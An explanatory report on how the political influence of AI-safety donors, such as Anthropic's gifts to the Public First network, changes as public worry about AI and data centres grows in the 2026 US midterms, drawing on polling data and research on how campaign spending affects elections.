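# How the Political Influence of AI Safety Money Changes as Public Concern Grows

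## What is AI safety money, and what could it change?

Safety-motivated giving is political money that people or organisations give mainly to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These risks include AI-assisted biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Such giving became visible in American politics in the 2026 midterm elections, when donors who favour stronger safeguards and donors from the AI industry each committed tens of millions of dollars. Voters grew more worried about AI over the same period, but often about problems other than these severe risks. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes public anger over the threat to jobs and over data centres, the power-hungry buildings that house AI computers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape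 key races in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress.

If voters come to want AI regulated anyway, a safety donor's money could matter less, matter more, or matter for different things. It could matter less because politicians who already hear from worried constituents may not need a donor to persuade them. It could matter more if that worry makes politicians receptive to briefings they would once have ignored. Or voters may settle whether Congress acts but have little say in what it enacts. Someone angry about a data centre's electricity use is not asking for tests of whether an AI model can help build a pathogen, so a donor might still affect whether the law requires such tests.

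The question mainly concerns the United States, where both of the large political networks fighting over AI policy operate, as do the companies that build most of the leading models. American law also lets one person give unlimited amounts to groups that campaign for or against candidates, which is why a handful of donors can matter. Those groups file reports with the government, so outsiders can trace much of the money.

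### The legal channels

The simplest channel is the direct contribution, a gift to a candidate's own campaign. An individual may give a federal candidate $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), a chart from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance. The primary and the general election count separately, so the limit is $7,000 per candidate over the cycle, as Inside Political Law (2025) explains. The FEC adjusts the limit for inflation in odd-numbered years. Because of the cap, the number of donors matters more than their wealth. A hundred engineers who each give the maximum supply a candidate with $700,000, while a billionaire can directly give only $7,000.

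Wealthy donors therefore turn to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces them to two court cases. The Supreme Court's January 2010 decision in *Citizens United* permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections, and a related case, *SpeechNow*, led to committees that pool such money. A super PAC may not give to candidates or parties, or coordinate its spending with a candidate. It buys its own advertisements, mailings and text messages, and must report its donors. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists the few donors that super PACs may not accept money from, including foreign nationals, national banks and federal contractors. The ban on contractors matters for AI companies that sell to the government.

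A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit named after a section of the US tax code. It may lobby without limit and do some campaign work, as long as campaign work is "not its primary activity", according to the IRS, the US tax authority. Ordinary charities may not campaign at all and may lobby only a little, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). A 501(c)(4) need not name its donors. It can also give money to a super PAC, whose filings then list the nonprofit but not its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* traced at least $5.5 million that reached safety-minded super PACs this way, and criticised the groups for demanding openness from AI companies while hiding their own donors.

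Lobbying means pressing legislators and officials over particular bills and rules, both during and between elections. Companies can pay for it directly. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

Donors can also give to political parties. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). A party can now spend unlimited amounts on a candidate's advertising and plan it with the campaign. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the ruling did not change the limits on what individuals may give to parties. An individual may give a national committee $44,300 a year, with separate allowances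 for special accounts such as the one for party headquarters. A donor who wants to give millions still needs a super PAC or a 501(c)(4).

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, a political network backed by technology investors and executives, launched in August 2025. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an entry in a campaign spending tracker, its largest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who have given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who have given $12.5 million each. Andreessen and Horowitz founded a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The network includes a super PAC that backs Democrats, Think Big, and another that backs Republicans, American Mission, as well as a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, that runs advertisements about policy. The network wants light regulation under a single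 set of national rules. In its launch statement, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the people who support them.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First some months later to counter it. The network has a similar structure: a 501(c)(4), Public First Action, sits above three super PACs, one Democratic, one Republican and one bipartisan. Its best-known donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. When it announced a $20 million gift in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed the aims it shares with the group, including openness about the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Both also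 oppose preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards in exchange.

Anthropic gave a second $20 million in July, bringing its total to $40 million. Anthropic (2026) says in its July announcement that neither gift may be used to influence any candidate's election. The money for campaigning came from other donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC, which can use it for or against candidates. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* also lists several Anthropic employees, a Google DeepMind employee and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Anthropic's gifts can still help campaigns indirectly. If they cover policy work and public education, other donors' unrestricted money is free for campaigns, and a large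 education budget makes it easier for the nonprofit to show that campaigning is not its primary activity.

Whether Anthropic's gifts count as safety-motivated depends on their main purpose, which outsiders cannot verify. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics suspect the company of pushing policies that would help its business. Anthropic replies that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should spare smaller developers. This addresses the charge that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups, but it addresses less fully the narrower worry that a company already following certain practices gains when the law forces its large rivals to adopt them. In Anthropic's case, sincere concern for safety and commercial advantage probably often favor the same policies.

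The motives of most other donors are even harder to judge, because Public First Action does not publish its donors. The group had raised $80 million by the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift, so roughly $60 million had come from other donors. Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI and Google (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026).

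The two networks are closer on policy than their rivalry suggests, and much of their contest is over how strict a law should be and who writes it. CNBC found that both accept some guardrails. Their main disagreement is over preemption, but even Carson regards it as natural if Congress passes a comprehensive law. Leading the Future says it supports New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, but it spent about $8 million opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a state legislator who had pushed for a stricter version.

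### What the money might do

Political money can work in at least four ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

AI safety money can **decide who wins** an election. Most people think of this effect first, and it is the easiest to overrate, because one changed result affects only one of the 535 seats in Congress. Before the New York primary, Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, argued that Bores, as one junior member, would be unlikely to have much effect on AI regulation in the next couple of years.

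Money can also **gain access**, meaning the time and attention of a politician or senior aide. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, told NPR that this kind of spending helps "shape who is at the table" when legislators draft a bill (republished by WYSU). Access does not guarantee agreement, and people who don't donate can get it too. Anthropic plans to advise presidential candidates of both parties on AI before the 2028 election (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*). A candidate might agree to meet the company because of its expertise, wealth or importance to the economy, and an observer would struggle to tell which.

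Money could also **change a vote or a bill's text**, and the text can matter as much as the vote. Before the RAISE Act became law, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, pressed legislators to soften its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. The bill still passed, but with lighter duties for companies. This doesn't show that donations caused the changes, but it does show how much donors could gain by influencing details that few voters follow, including safety donors who pay for expert drafting.

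Finally, money can **deter politicians from taking a side**. Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funded in 2024. Sledge describes the method as raising a huge sum, then punishing candidates who favour unwelcome regulation and rewarding allies in both parties. White expected whichever AI network won in New York to use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates".

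Deterrence may be the cheapest of these effects when it works, since a threat reaches hundreds of politicians the super PAC never spends money on. But it lasts only as long as politicians believe the threat. After the November elections, White (2026) argued in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that these committees get much of their leverage in Congress from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that expensive defeats had weakened it.

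Safety donors spend partly to remove that fear. When Public First Action announced its fundraising total, Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The group also announced a $15 million campaign in support of Republicans who had backed guardrails, including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton. This is counter-spending, or money one side spends in response to the other's. Cohen told Transformer that he gave his $500,000 because he was worried about the AI industry's political spending and wanted to "counteract as much of that as I can". The value of such a gift depends on how much of a threat the opposing money poses. If voters would protect a pro-regulation politician anyway, a donor's reassurance is worth less, though the donor's help with a bill's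 wording might be worth as much as before.

### Concern, salience and the next dollar

Public concern about AI is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks, while salience is how much the issue is on their minds and affects their vote. Concern is high but salience is low when voters say that AI is very worrying and then choose a candidate because of rents or immigration. Politicians have reason to fear those voters' opinions on AI only if those opinions could lose them votes. Anthropic's July announcement uses "salience" in this sense when it describes the gift as one way to "raise the salience" of the policy debate. At the time, most Americans were already telling pollsters that they wanted more regulation.

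A donor deciding whether to give to a campaign again needs to know its marginal value, which is what one more dollar would achieve given all the money already spent. This can differ from its average value, which is everything the campaign achieved divided by everything it cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 congressional offices are open to supporting a rule on testing AI models. The first $1 million of briefings and lobbying wins over 40 of them, the second million wins 15 more, and the third wins the last 5. The average is 20 offices per million, but a fourth million would win none.

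Public concern can increase or reduce the number of offices the money adds. Suppose worried constituents had already persuaded 45 of the 60 offices. The campaign would still finish with all 60 on its side and look just as successful, but its $3 million would have added 15 offices instead of 60. If the same worry had instead widened the pool of persuadable offices from 60 to 200, the campaign would still have had many offices left to win over with its third million. Finding out which effect is larger requires evidence.

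Leverage is how much one donor can change an outcome, or the content of a policy, per dollar. A donor can lose leverage even as the cause advances. If twenty groups join a campaign for AI regulation, Congress may become more likely to pass a law, while each original donor has less say over whether that law deals with biological weapons or with electricity bills.

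## How worried is the public about AI, and does the worry decide votes?

About half of American adults feel more concerned than excited about AI, and that share has hardly changed since 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, the reverse, or equally both. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, 38% were more concerned than excited. That rose to 52% by summer 2023, and was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, so the small changes since 2023 could be chance. Pew also found 37% in 2021, but it used a longer question that described AI as programs that learn human tasks.

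This flat line seems at odds with talk of a growing backlash. One reason may be that Pew's question does not measure intensity, so someone who goes from slightly uneasy to furious gives the same answer both times. Another may be that people have grown more worried about particular effects of AI. The share of Pew's respondents who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, while only 5% expect more jobs. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* found that 63% of voters opposed data centres in or near their community in July 2026, up 21 points since the pollster last asked. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*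 (September 2026).

Voters already had a poor opinion of AI by early March 2026. In an NBC News (2026) poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March, 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively (Fortune, 2026), and 57% thought its costs outweighed its benefits (The Washington Times, 2026). Opinion then seems to have worsened. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a report for the polling project Navigator Research, found that AI's favourability fell sharply between December 2025 and September 2026, even though a majority of respondents said they used AI at least once a day.

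### How AI ranks against other issues

All these answers come from polls that asked about AI. When pollsters don't bring it up, few people mention it. Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country in their own words. In autumn 2026, 26% named government, 17% inflation and 1% technology, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which has no separate row for AI. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters a similar open question in February. AI had no category of its own there either, and the answers grouped under "other" came to 6%.

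Asking about AI by name raises the figure, but not to the level of the leading issues. Boudreau found that 16% named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December but far below the shares for the cost of living and jobs. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports an October NBC poll in which 3% of voters considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country.

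The November exit polls gave a very different impression. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were crucial or a major factor in their vote for Congress, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. The big networks have traditionally shared one exit poll, so both reports may be based on the same interviews.

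| What respondents said | Share | When (2026) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would oppose a new data centre in their community | 76% | November | Stanciuc |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% | November | Stanciuc |
| AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited | 52% | June | Pew Research Center |
| AI is a policy priority | 16% | September | Boudreau |
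| AI data centres are the country's most important issue | 3% | October | Reason |
| Technology is the country's most important problem (own words) | 1% | Autumn | Gallup |

Much of the gap between 56% and 3% comes from the form of the question. A voter can call several issues "major" but can name only one as the most important. In 2026, many voters considered AI a major issue, but very few ranked it first. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that in a separate Associated Press election survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

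Poll questions that allow only one answer may still understate how much AI matters to voters. Reason argues that voters dislike data centres mainly because they expect higher electricity prices, and notes that the largest group in the October NBC poll named the cost of living as their top concern. A voter angry about a power bill would be counted under the cost of living, even if they blamed a data centre. Such an undercount is plausible, though a lower bill might be enough to satisfy that voter.

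### The data-centre ballot measures

On 3 November voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Most proposed bans, moratoriums (temporary halts to construction) or tighter zoning. Stanciuc reports that the side opposed to data centres won 40 of the 41, while Reason counts 39. The one loss in Stanciuc's count was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among the concerns behind the votes.

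These results are good evidence of what voters in those places want, because voters were making real decisions with no party label attached. They are weaker evidence of how much voters care about the issue, since someone who has come to vote for a governor can mark one more box with almost no effort. The 41 places also aren't a representative sample of the country, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project.

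Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, offers better evidence that the issue can lead voters to remove a politician. Residents voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. A recall is a vote on removing an official before the term ends, so residents could judge the officials' stance on the data centre without also weighing a slate of national issues. But the recall, like the 41 measures, was about a building and its effects on the neighbours, so it did not test whether voters would punish a politician for opposing safety tests of AI models.

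### Which worries, and whose

Many safety donors care most about existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). In a 2025 poll by Seismic, every demographic group ranked it last among its worries about AI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked relatively high. The concerns of donors and the public still overlap, because people can find a danger alarming even if they rank it last, and because large cyberattacks are among the severe risks that donors want to reduce. They overlap less on loss of control over AI systems.

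Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists electricity rates, water use and job creation as concerns in both parties. Polling by Harvard's Salata Institute (2026) found that support for a nearby data centre depended more on whether people thought it would make their community a better or worse place to live than on any other single factor, including electricity prices. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He told Transformer that rich technologists' talk of extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest.

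Republicans and Democrats are about equally uneasy about AI in general. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Pew's text as reposted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in earlier years.

In two polls, Democrats were much more likely than Trump supporters to oppose a data centre near their home. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes an October CNBC poll in which 63% of voters, and 80% of Democrats, did not want one nearby. Among supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement, 40% opposed a data centre within 10 miles of their home and 29% supported one. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a July poll for Politico that asked about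 a distance of 3 miles and found lower opposition on both sides, at 53% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 33% of Trump voters. (The firm that ran it, Public First, shares its name with the safety-minded political network.) The levels are hard to compare because the polls asked different people different questions.

People can also oppose a data centre without wanting AI to slow down. In the CNBC poll, more MAGA supporters opposed a local data centre than supported one, but nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. A Republican legislator could satisfy both preferences by restricting construction near homes without restricting AI developers.

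### Did AI change anyone's vote?

Exit polls cannot show whether worry about AI decides votes, because pollsters interview people only once, after they have voted. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centres can truthfully call them a major factor, but would have voted Democratic even if nobody had built one. CBS News found that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats. It also found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans, so for most of them opposition did not outweigh party loyalty. It might count for more in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party.

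The election results are also hard to interpret. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on their AI records and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were "boosters". But it does not give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, and if that share was just as high, being a booster made no difference. Republicans also had other troubles. Most voters seemed exhausted and exasperated by Trump, according to an Associated Press survey reported in PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

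However, Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, and that campaign operatives from both parties had said before the election that the message was performing poorly. It argues that Democrats struggled to set themselves apart because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres. If so, the issue changed what candidates promised but not who won. Alternatively, Democrats may have run these advertisements in the races they were most likely to lose.

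Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same voters before and after a campaign, to see who switched and why. They could also run experiments that show people otherwise identical candidates with randomly chosen positions on AI. The 2026 exit polls used neither method. The NBC question also combined "AI and data centres" in one item, so researchers cannot tell how many of the 56% were worried about the technology and how many about the buildings.

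### What could make salience jump or fade

Salience can change much faster than concern. In Napolitan's repeated survey, the share of voters whose top issue was ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, rose from 5% to 13% within about a week in January 2026. By mid-February it had fallen to 6%.

Data centres became a public concern more slowly. In December 2025 only 11% of Americans had heard "a lot" about new ones in the United States, according to polling by the campaign group Climate Power (2026). Newsweek reports that Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres over the following year, so politicians helped create the public attention they were responding to. The issue also became more partisan. In March, voters told NBC that they trusted neither party to deal with AI. In November, an exit poll for Climate Power found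 that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Climate Power campaigns on the issue, so the exact figure deserves some caution. If Democrats keep that advantage, they have a reason to keep talking about data centres, though Republicans may come to see them as a Democratic issue.

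In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which a dramatic event alarms the public, people demand a quick solution, and interest fades as they learn what a solution would cost and a newer problem takes its place. Downs thought this most likely for problems that do not hurt most people directly. By that standard, electricity bills and lay-offs could hold attention for years, because people are regularly reminded of them. Most voters get no such reminders about loss of control over AI. A serious incident, such as a large AI-enabled cyberattack, could make it a prominent concern overnight, but attention might last only months unless more incidents followed. Anger over data centres could fade too, if moratoriums stop the projects that provoke it or if both parties adopt the same position and voters have nobody to punish. Downs added that agencies and programmes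 set up by governments at the peak of attention usually outlast it, so even a brief surge could produce lasting rules.

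## How much does campaign spending change who wins?

Candidates who spend more usually win, but much of that pattern would exist even if money had no effect on voters. Donors like to back likely winners, because a winner can do something for them afterwards. Strong candidates also attract money and votes. Levitt (1994) pointed out in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes* that an impressive challenger would spend a lot and get a high share of the vote even if the spending achieved nothing.

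The bias can also run the other way, because incumbents in trouble raise and spend more than safe ones, so heavy spending by incumbents tends to go with poor results. Political scientists argued for years about how much this hides the effect of incumbents' spending. Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno thought it hid a great deal, while Jacobson defended the older finding that challengers' spending matters and incumbents' matters much less.

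For the same reason, a super PAC's win rate is a poor measure of its influence. Goodliffe and Herrnson's *The Impact of Organizational Characteristics on Super PAC Spending in Congressional Elections* describes the estate agents' super PAC, which spent $63 million between 2018 and 2024, mostly on incumbents in general elections. Incumbents usually win anyway. Groups that try to change who holds office concentrate on close races, where they lose more often but their money is more likely to affect the result.

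Levitt's solution was to study US House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, and to check whether a challenger who spent more the second time also won a larger share of the vote. Comparing the two races removes the effect of anything that stayed the same, such as the candidates' charm and the district's politics. The estimated effect of challengers' spending was about a tenth of what earlier studies had found, and Levitt concluded that spending had an extremely small effect for both challengers and incumbents. The method can't remove the effect of things that changed between the races, such as a scandal. Rematches may also differ from other races because voters already know both candidates.

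### Television advertising

Later researchers found a way to compare voters who saw different numbers of advertisements for reasons unrelated to their politics. American regulators assign each county to a television market, and campaigns buy airtime for the whole market. Voters in similar neighbouring counties can therefore see very different numbers of advertisements. Fayette County in rural Illinois belongs to the St. Louis market, where stations aired thousands of presidential advertisements in the last 60 days of the 2008 campaign. Stations in neighbouring Shelby County's market aired fewer than twenty.

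Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, made thousands of such comparisons for the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. When the average adult saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, the gap between the candidates' vote shares moved by about half a percentage point. Advertising cost roughly $170 per persuaded voter, similar to direct mail or a good commercial phone bank. They also checked whether future advertising appeared to affect past results, which would have revealed a flaw in the method, and found that it did not.

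In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2021) extended the approach to more than 4,500 general-election races between 2000 and 2018. A candidate who aired 100 more advertisements than the opponent in the last two months gained about 0.02 percentage points of the vote in a presidential race. The gain was 0.04 to 0.06 points in a Senate race, 0.08 to 0.09 in a House race and about 0.35 in a race for state treasurer. They estimated that a vote cost about $365 for president, $200 for the Senate and $125 for governor.

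These effects are real but small. Even going from an extreme advertising disadvantage to an extreme advantage moved a House candidate's vote share by only about 0.9 percentage points. That could decide a nearly tied race, but few races are that close. Most of the estimates also come from the broadcast television era, which is now ending. Wesleyan Media Project's *Groups account for over 60 percent of spending* reports that in the 2026 cycle, advertisers in Senate races had spent more on streaming television ($116 million) than on broadcast ($112 million). Streaming lets campaigns choose households more precisely, which could lower the cost of winning each vote, but we can't tell whether it does from studies of broadcast advertising.

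### Knocking on doors, calling and posting leaflets

Experiments avoid most of these problems because the researcher randomly chooses which voters a campaign contacts. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments and ran nine more with a canvassing organisation. In the earlier studies, contact in the last two months of a general election raised support for the favoured candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess was that campaign contact persuaded one voter in 800, which they treated as zero. The average effect in the nine new experiments was also zero.

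The visits in the canvassing experiments had no average effect, even though most of the voters had received no other persuasive visit. This is evidence against the idea that voters had already heard too many messages for another to affect them. Opponents could not have cancelled out the effect either, since they did not know which voters were in the experiment.

This result is roughly compatible with the television studies, because Kalla and Broockman had few experiments on television and their interval includes effects of a few tenths of a point, about what the border comparisons found. An effect that small is negligible for one leaflet but can add up across a state. The researchers disagree more about how advertising works. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that it mainly changed which party's supporters turned out, while Sides and colleagues found that it mainly changed people's minds.

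An average effect of zero also allows for exceptions. Kalla and Broockman found that voters were persuaded in general elections when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side worked hard to identify the voters who would object to them. Their partner organisation ran experiments early in the campaign to learn which kinds of voters responded, then focused on those voters. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polling and intuition.

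The choice of advertisement also matters. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which left-leaning campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Watching an advertisement immediately raised support for the favoured candidate by an average of 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races for Congress and state office, 1.2 points in similar races in 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The lasting effect on people watching at home would be much smaller. Advertisements that worked 50% better than average were common, but neither academic theories nor consultants' rules of thumb reliably predicted which ones would. Features that seemed to help in 2018 often failed to help in 2020.

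### Primaries and obscure races

Most voters in a general election can choose by party without knowing anything else about the candidates. In a primary, everyone on the ballot belongs to the same party, so an advertisement may supply most of what a voter knows. The same may be true of candidates for obscure offices, even though voters can still see their party. In the surveys that Sides and colleagues used, 15% of respondents could not place presidential candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, while 47% could not place House candidates. Advertising reduced the number who could not place the candidates far more in House races than in presidential ones.

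There is less direct evidence that campaigning sways primaries than their reputation among donors suggests. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 4.5 points in primaries, many times their figure for general elections. But that average rested on only seven estimates, and its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4, so the true effect could be zero. The largest estimate, 42 points, came from a test in which the candidate personally visited voters, and the most precise, 1.4 points, came from a test of mail. Their evidence is stronger for ballot measures, which, like primaries, don't give voters party labels to choose between. The average effect there was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0.

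Bird and Peress (2025), in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, studied the primaries of 2000 to 2016 using surveys of more than 800,000 people. They looked at people who saw advertisements by accident because they shared a television market with a neighbouring state that was about to vote, while their own primary was weeks away. They estimated that in an evenly matched two-candidate race, a candidate's share would rise by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points if everyone saw ten more positive advertisements for that candidate.

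Whether that effect is larger than in a general election depends on which study it is compared with. Bird and Peress compare their result with two older studies of presidential general elections, which imply gains of 1.5 points and of 4.2 to 5.8 points for the same amount of advertising. They judged advertising to be somewhat less effective in primaries than the second study implies it is in general elections. Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate, however, implies that ten extra advertisements would add only about a tenth of a point in a general election, which makes the effect in primaries look more than fifteen times as large. Part of that gap may come from the method, because Bird and Peress measured what people told pollsters weeks before their own primary. Rival campaigns had not yet turned to those people, and some of the effect may have faded before they voted.

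So money probably does have more influence in primaries, though how much more is uncertain. The difference may be smaller in the primaries that attract the most money. In a race such as the New York contest that drew in both AI networks, voters hear a lot about the candidates from all sides, so they learn less from one more advertisement.

### From an advertisement to a chance of winning

An invented example shows how an effect on votes can change who wins. Two candidates compete in a House primary in which 80,000 people will vote. A super PAC spends $480,000 supporting one of them, enough for each voter to see ten extra advertisements. That candidate's vote share rises by 2 points, towards the low end of Bird and Peress's range.

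Two percentage points of 80,000 votes is 1,600 votes. The opponent loses each vote the candidate gains, so the lead changes by 3,200. Dividing $480,000 by 3,200 gives $150 for each vote of lead, which falls between Sides and colleagues' figures for governor and Senate races. The real price could be much higher in a big city, where most of a station's viewers live outside the district.

What a vote is worth depends on how likely it is to be decisive. Suppose that the candidate's final share follows a bell curve around the expected share, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that about two results in three fall within 5 points of the forecast. The chance of winning is then the part of the curve that lies above 50%. (In symbols, it is Φ((*m* − 50)/5), where *m* is the expected share and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.) The same $480,000 has very different effects in a close race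 and a lopsided one:

| Expected share before the advertisements | Chance of winning before | Chance of winning after | Cost of each added percentage point of winning chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 66% | about $31,000 |
| 35% | 0.1% | 0.5% | about $1.45 million |

A vote costs $150 in both races, but raising the chance of winning by a given amount costs about 47 times as much in the lopsided one. That ratio depends heavily on how uncertain the result is assumed to be. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the money would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 58% in the close race and from 7% to 10% in the lopsided one, so the ratio would fall below three. A donor who gives before anyone has polled a race faces uncertainty closer to this level, and has less reason to be confident about which races are close.

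The calculation also assumes that the opponent does not respond. If the opponent buys an equal number of equally good advertisements, the lead may not change. The first side's spending would still have been useful, because without it the opponent's advertisements would have gone unanswered. But a donor who ignores the opponent's response will overestimate how much the spending will improve the lead.

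### Why later dollars achieve less

Within the range that campaigns normally reach, researchers have found little sign that later advertisements win fewer votes than earlier ones. Sides and colleagues found that votes rose roughly in proportion to a candidate's advertising lead, with returns falling only at very high levels, and Spenkuch and Toniatti also found roughly constant returns. Returns must eventually fall, since the number of people who might change their vote is limited.

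Even if every dollar buys the same number of votes, the chance of winning does not keep rising at the same rate. In the close primary above, the first $480,000 raises the chance of winning by 16 percentage points. If each further $480,000 also adds 2 points to the candidate's vote share, the second raises the chance of winning by 13 percentage points, the third by 10 and the fourth by 6. By then the candidate is about 95% likely to win, and further donations mostly increase the margin of victory.

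In the last weeks before an election, broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rate, but they may charge super PACs far more. A large donor who has reached the $7,000 limit for a candidate and gives further money to a super PAC can therefore expect each dollar to buy fewer advertisements.

Testing partly offsets this decline. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign in which making an advertisement cost $15,000 and testing it cost $2.50 per person. For media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million, the campaign did best when it spent roughly 10% to 13% of the budget on experiments. A campaign can use the best advertisement for all its airtime, so the same test is worth more to a campaign that buys more airtime. Big, well-run networks may therefore get more votes per dollar than small ones, despite diminishing returns.

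### Is early money worth more?

Some political donors believe that a gift loses half its value after Memorial Day, at the end of May. Others would rather a campaign receive $3,000 one year before the election than $10,000 after the primaries. These estimates come from the experience of donors and campaign staff, who see things that researchers miss but rarely learn what would have happened if the money had arrived at a different time.

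Most of the evidence suggests that money spent early on persuading voters in a general election has little lasting effect. In a Texas experiment summarised by Spenkuch and Toniatti, researchers randomised when a television campaign started in 18 markets, eleven months before the 2006 election for governor. The advertisements changed opinions noticeably, but the effect had almost vanished within one to two weeks. Kalla and Broockman found the same pattern across several experiments. Contact more than two months before a general election seemed to persuade people when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had gone in the experiments where they measured it again later. Sides and colleagues found that summer advertising had no effect on results, while advertisements in September were about as effective as those in October.

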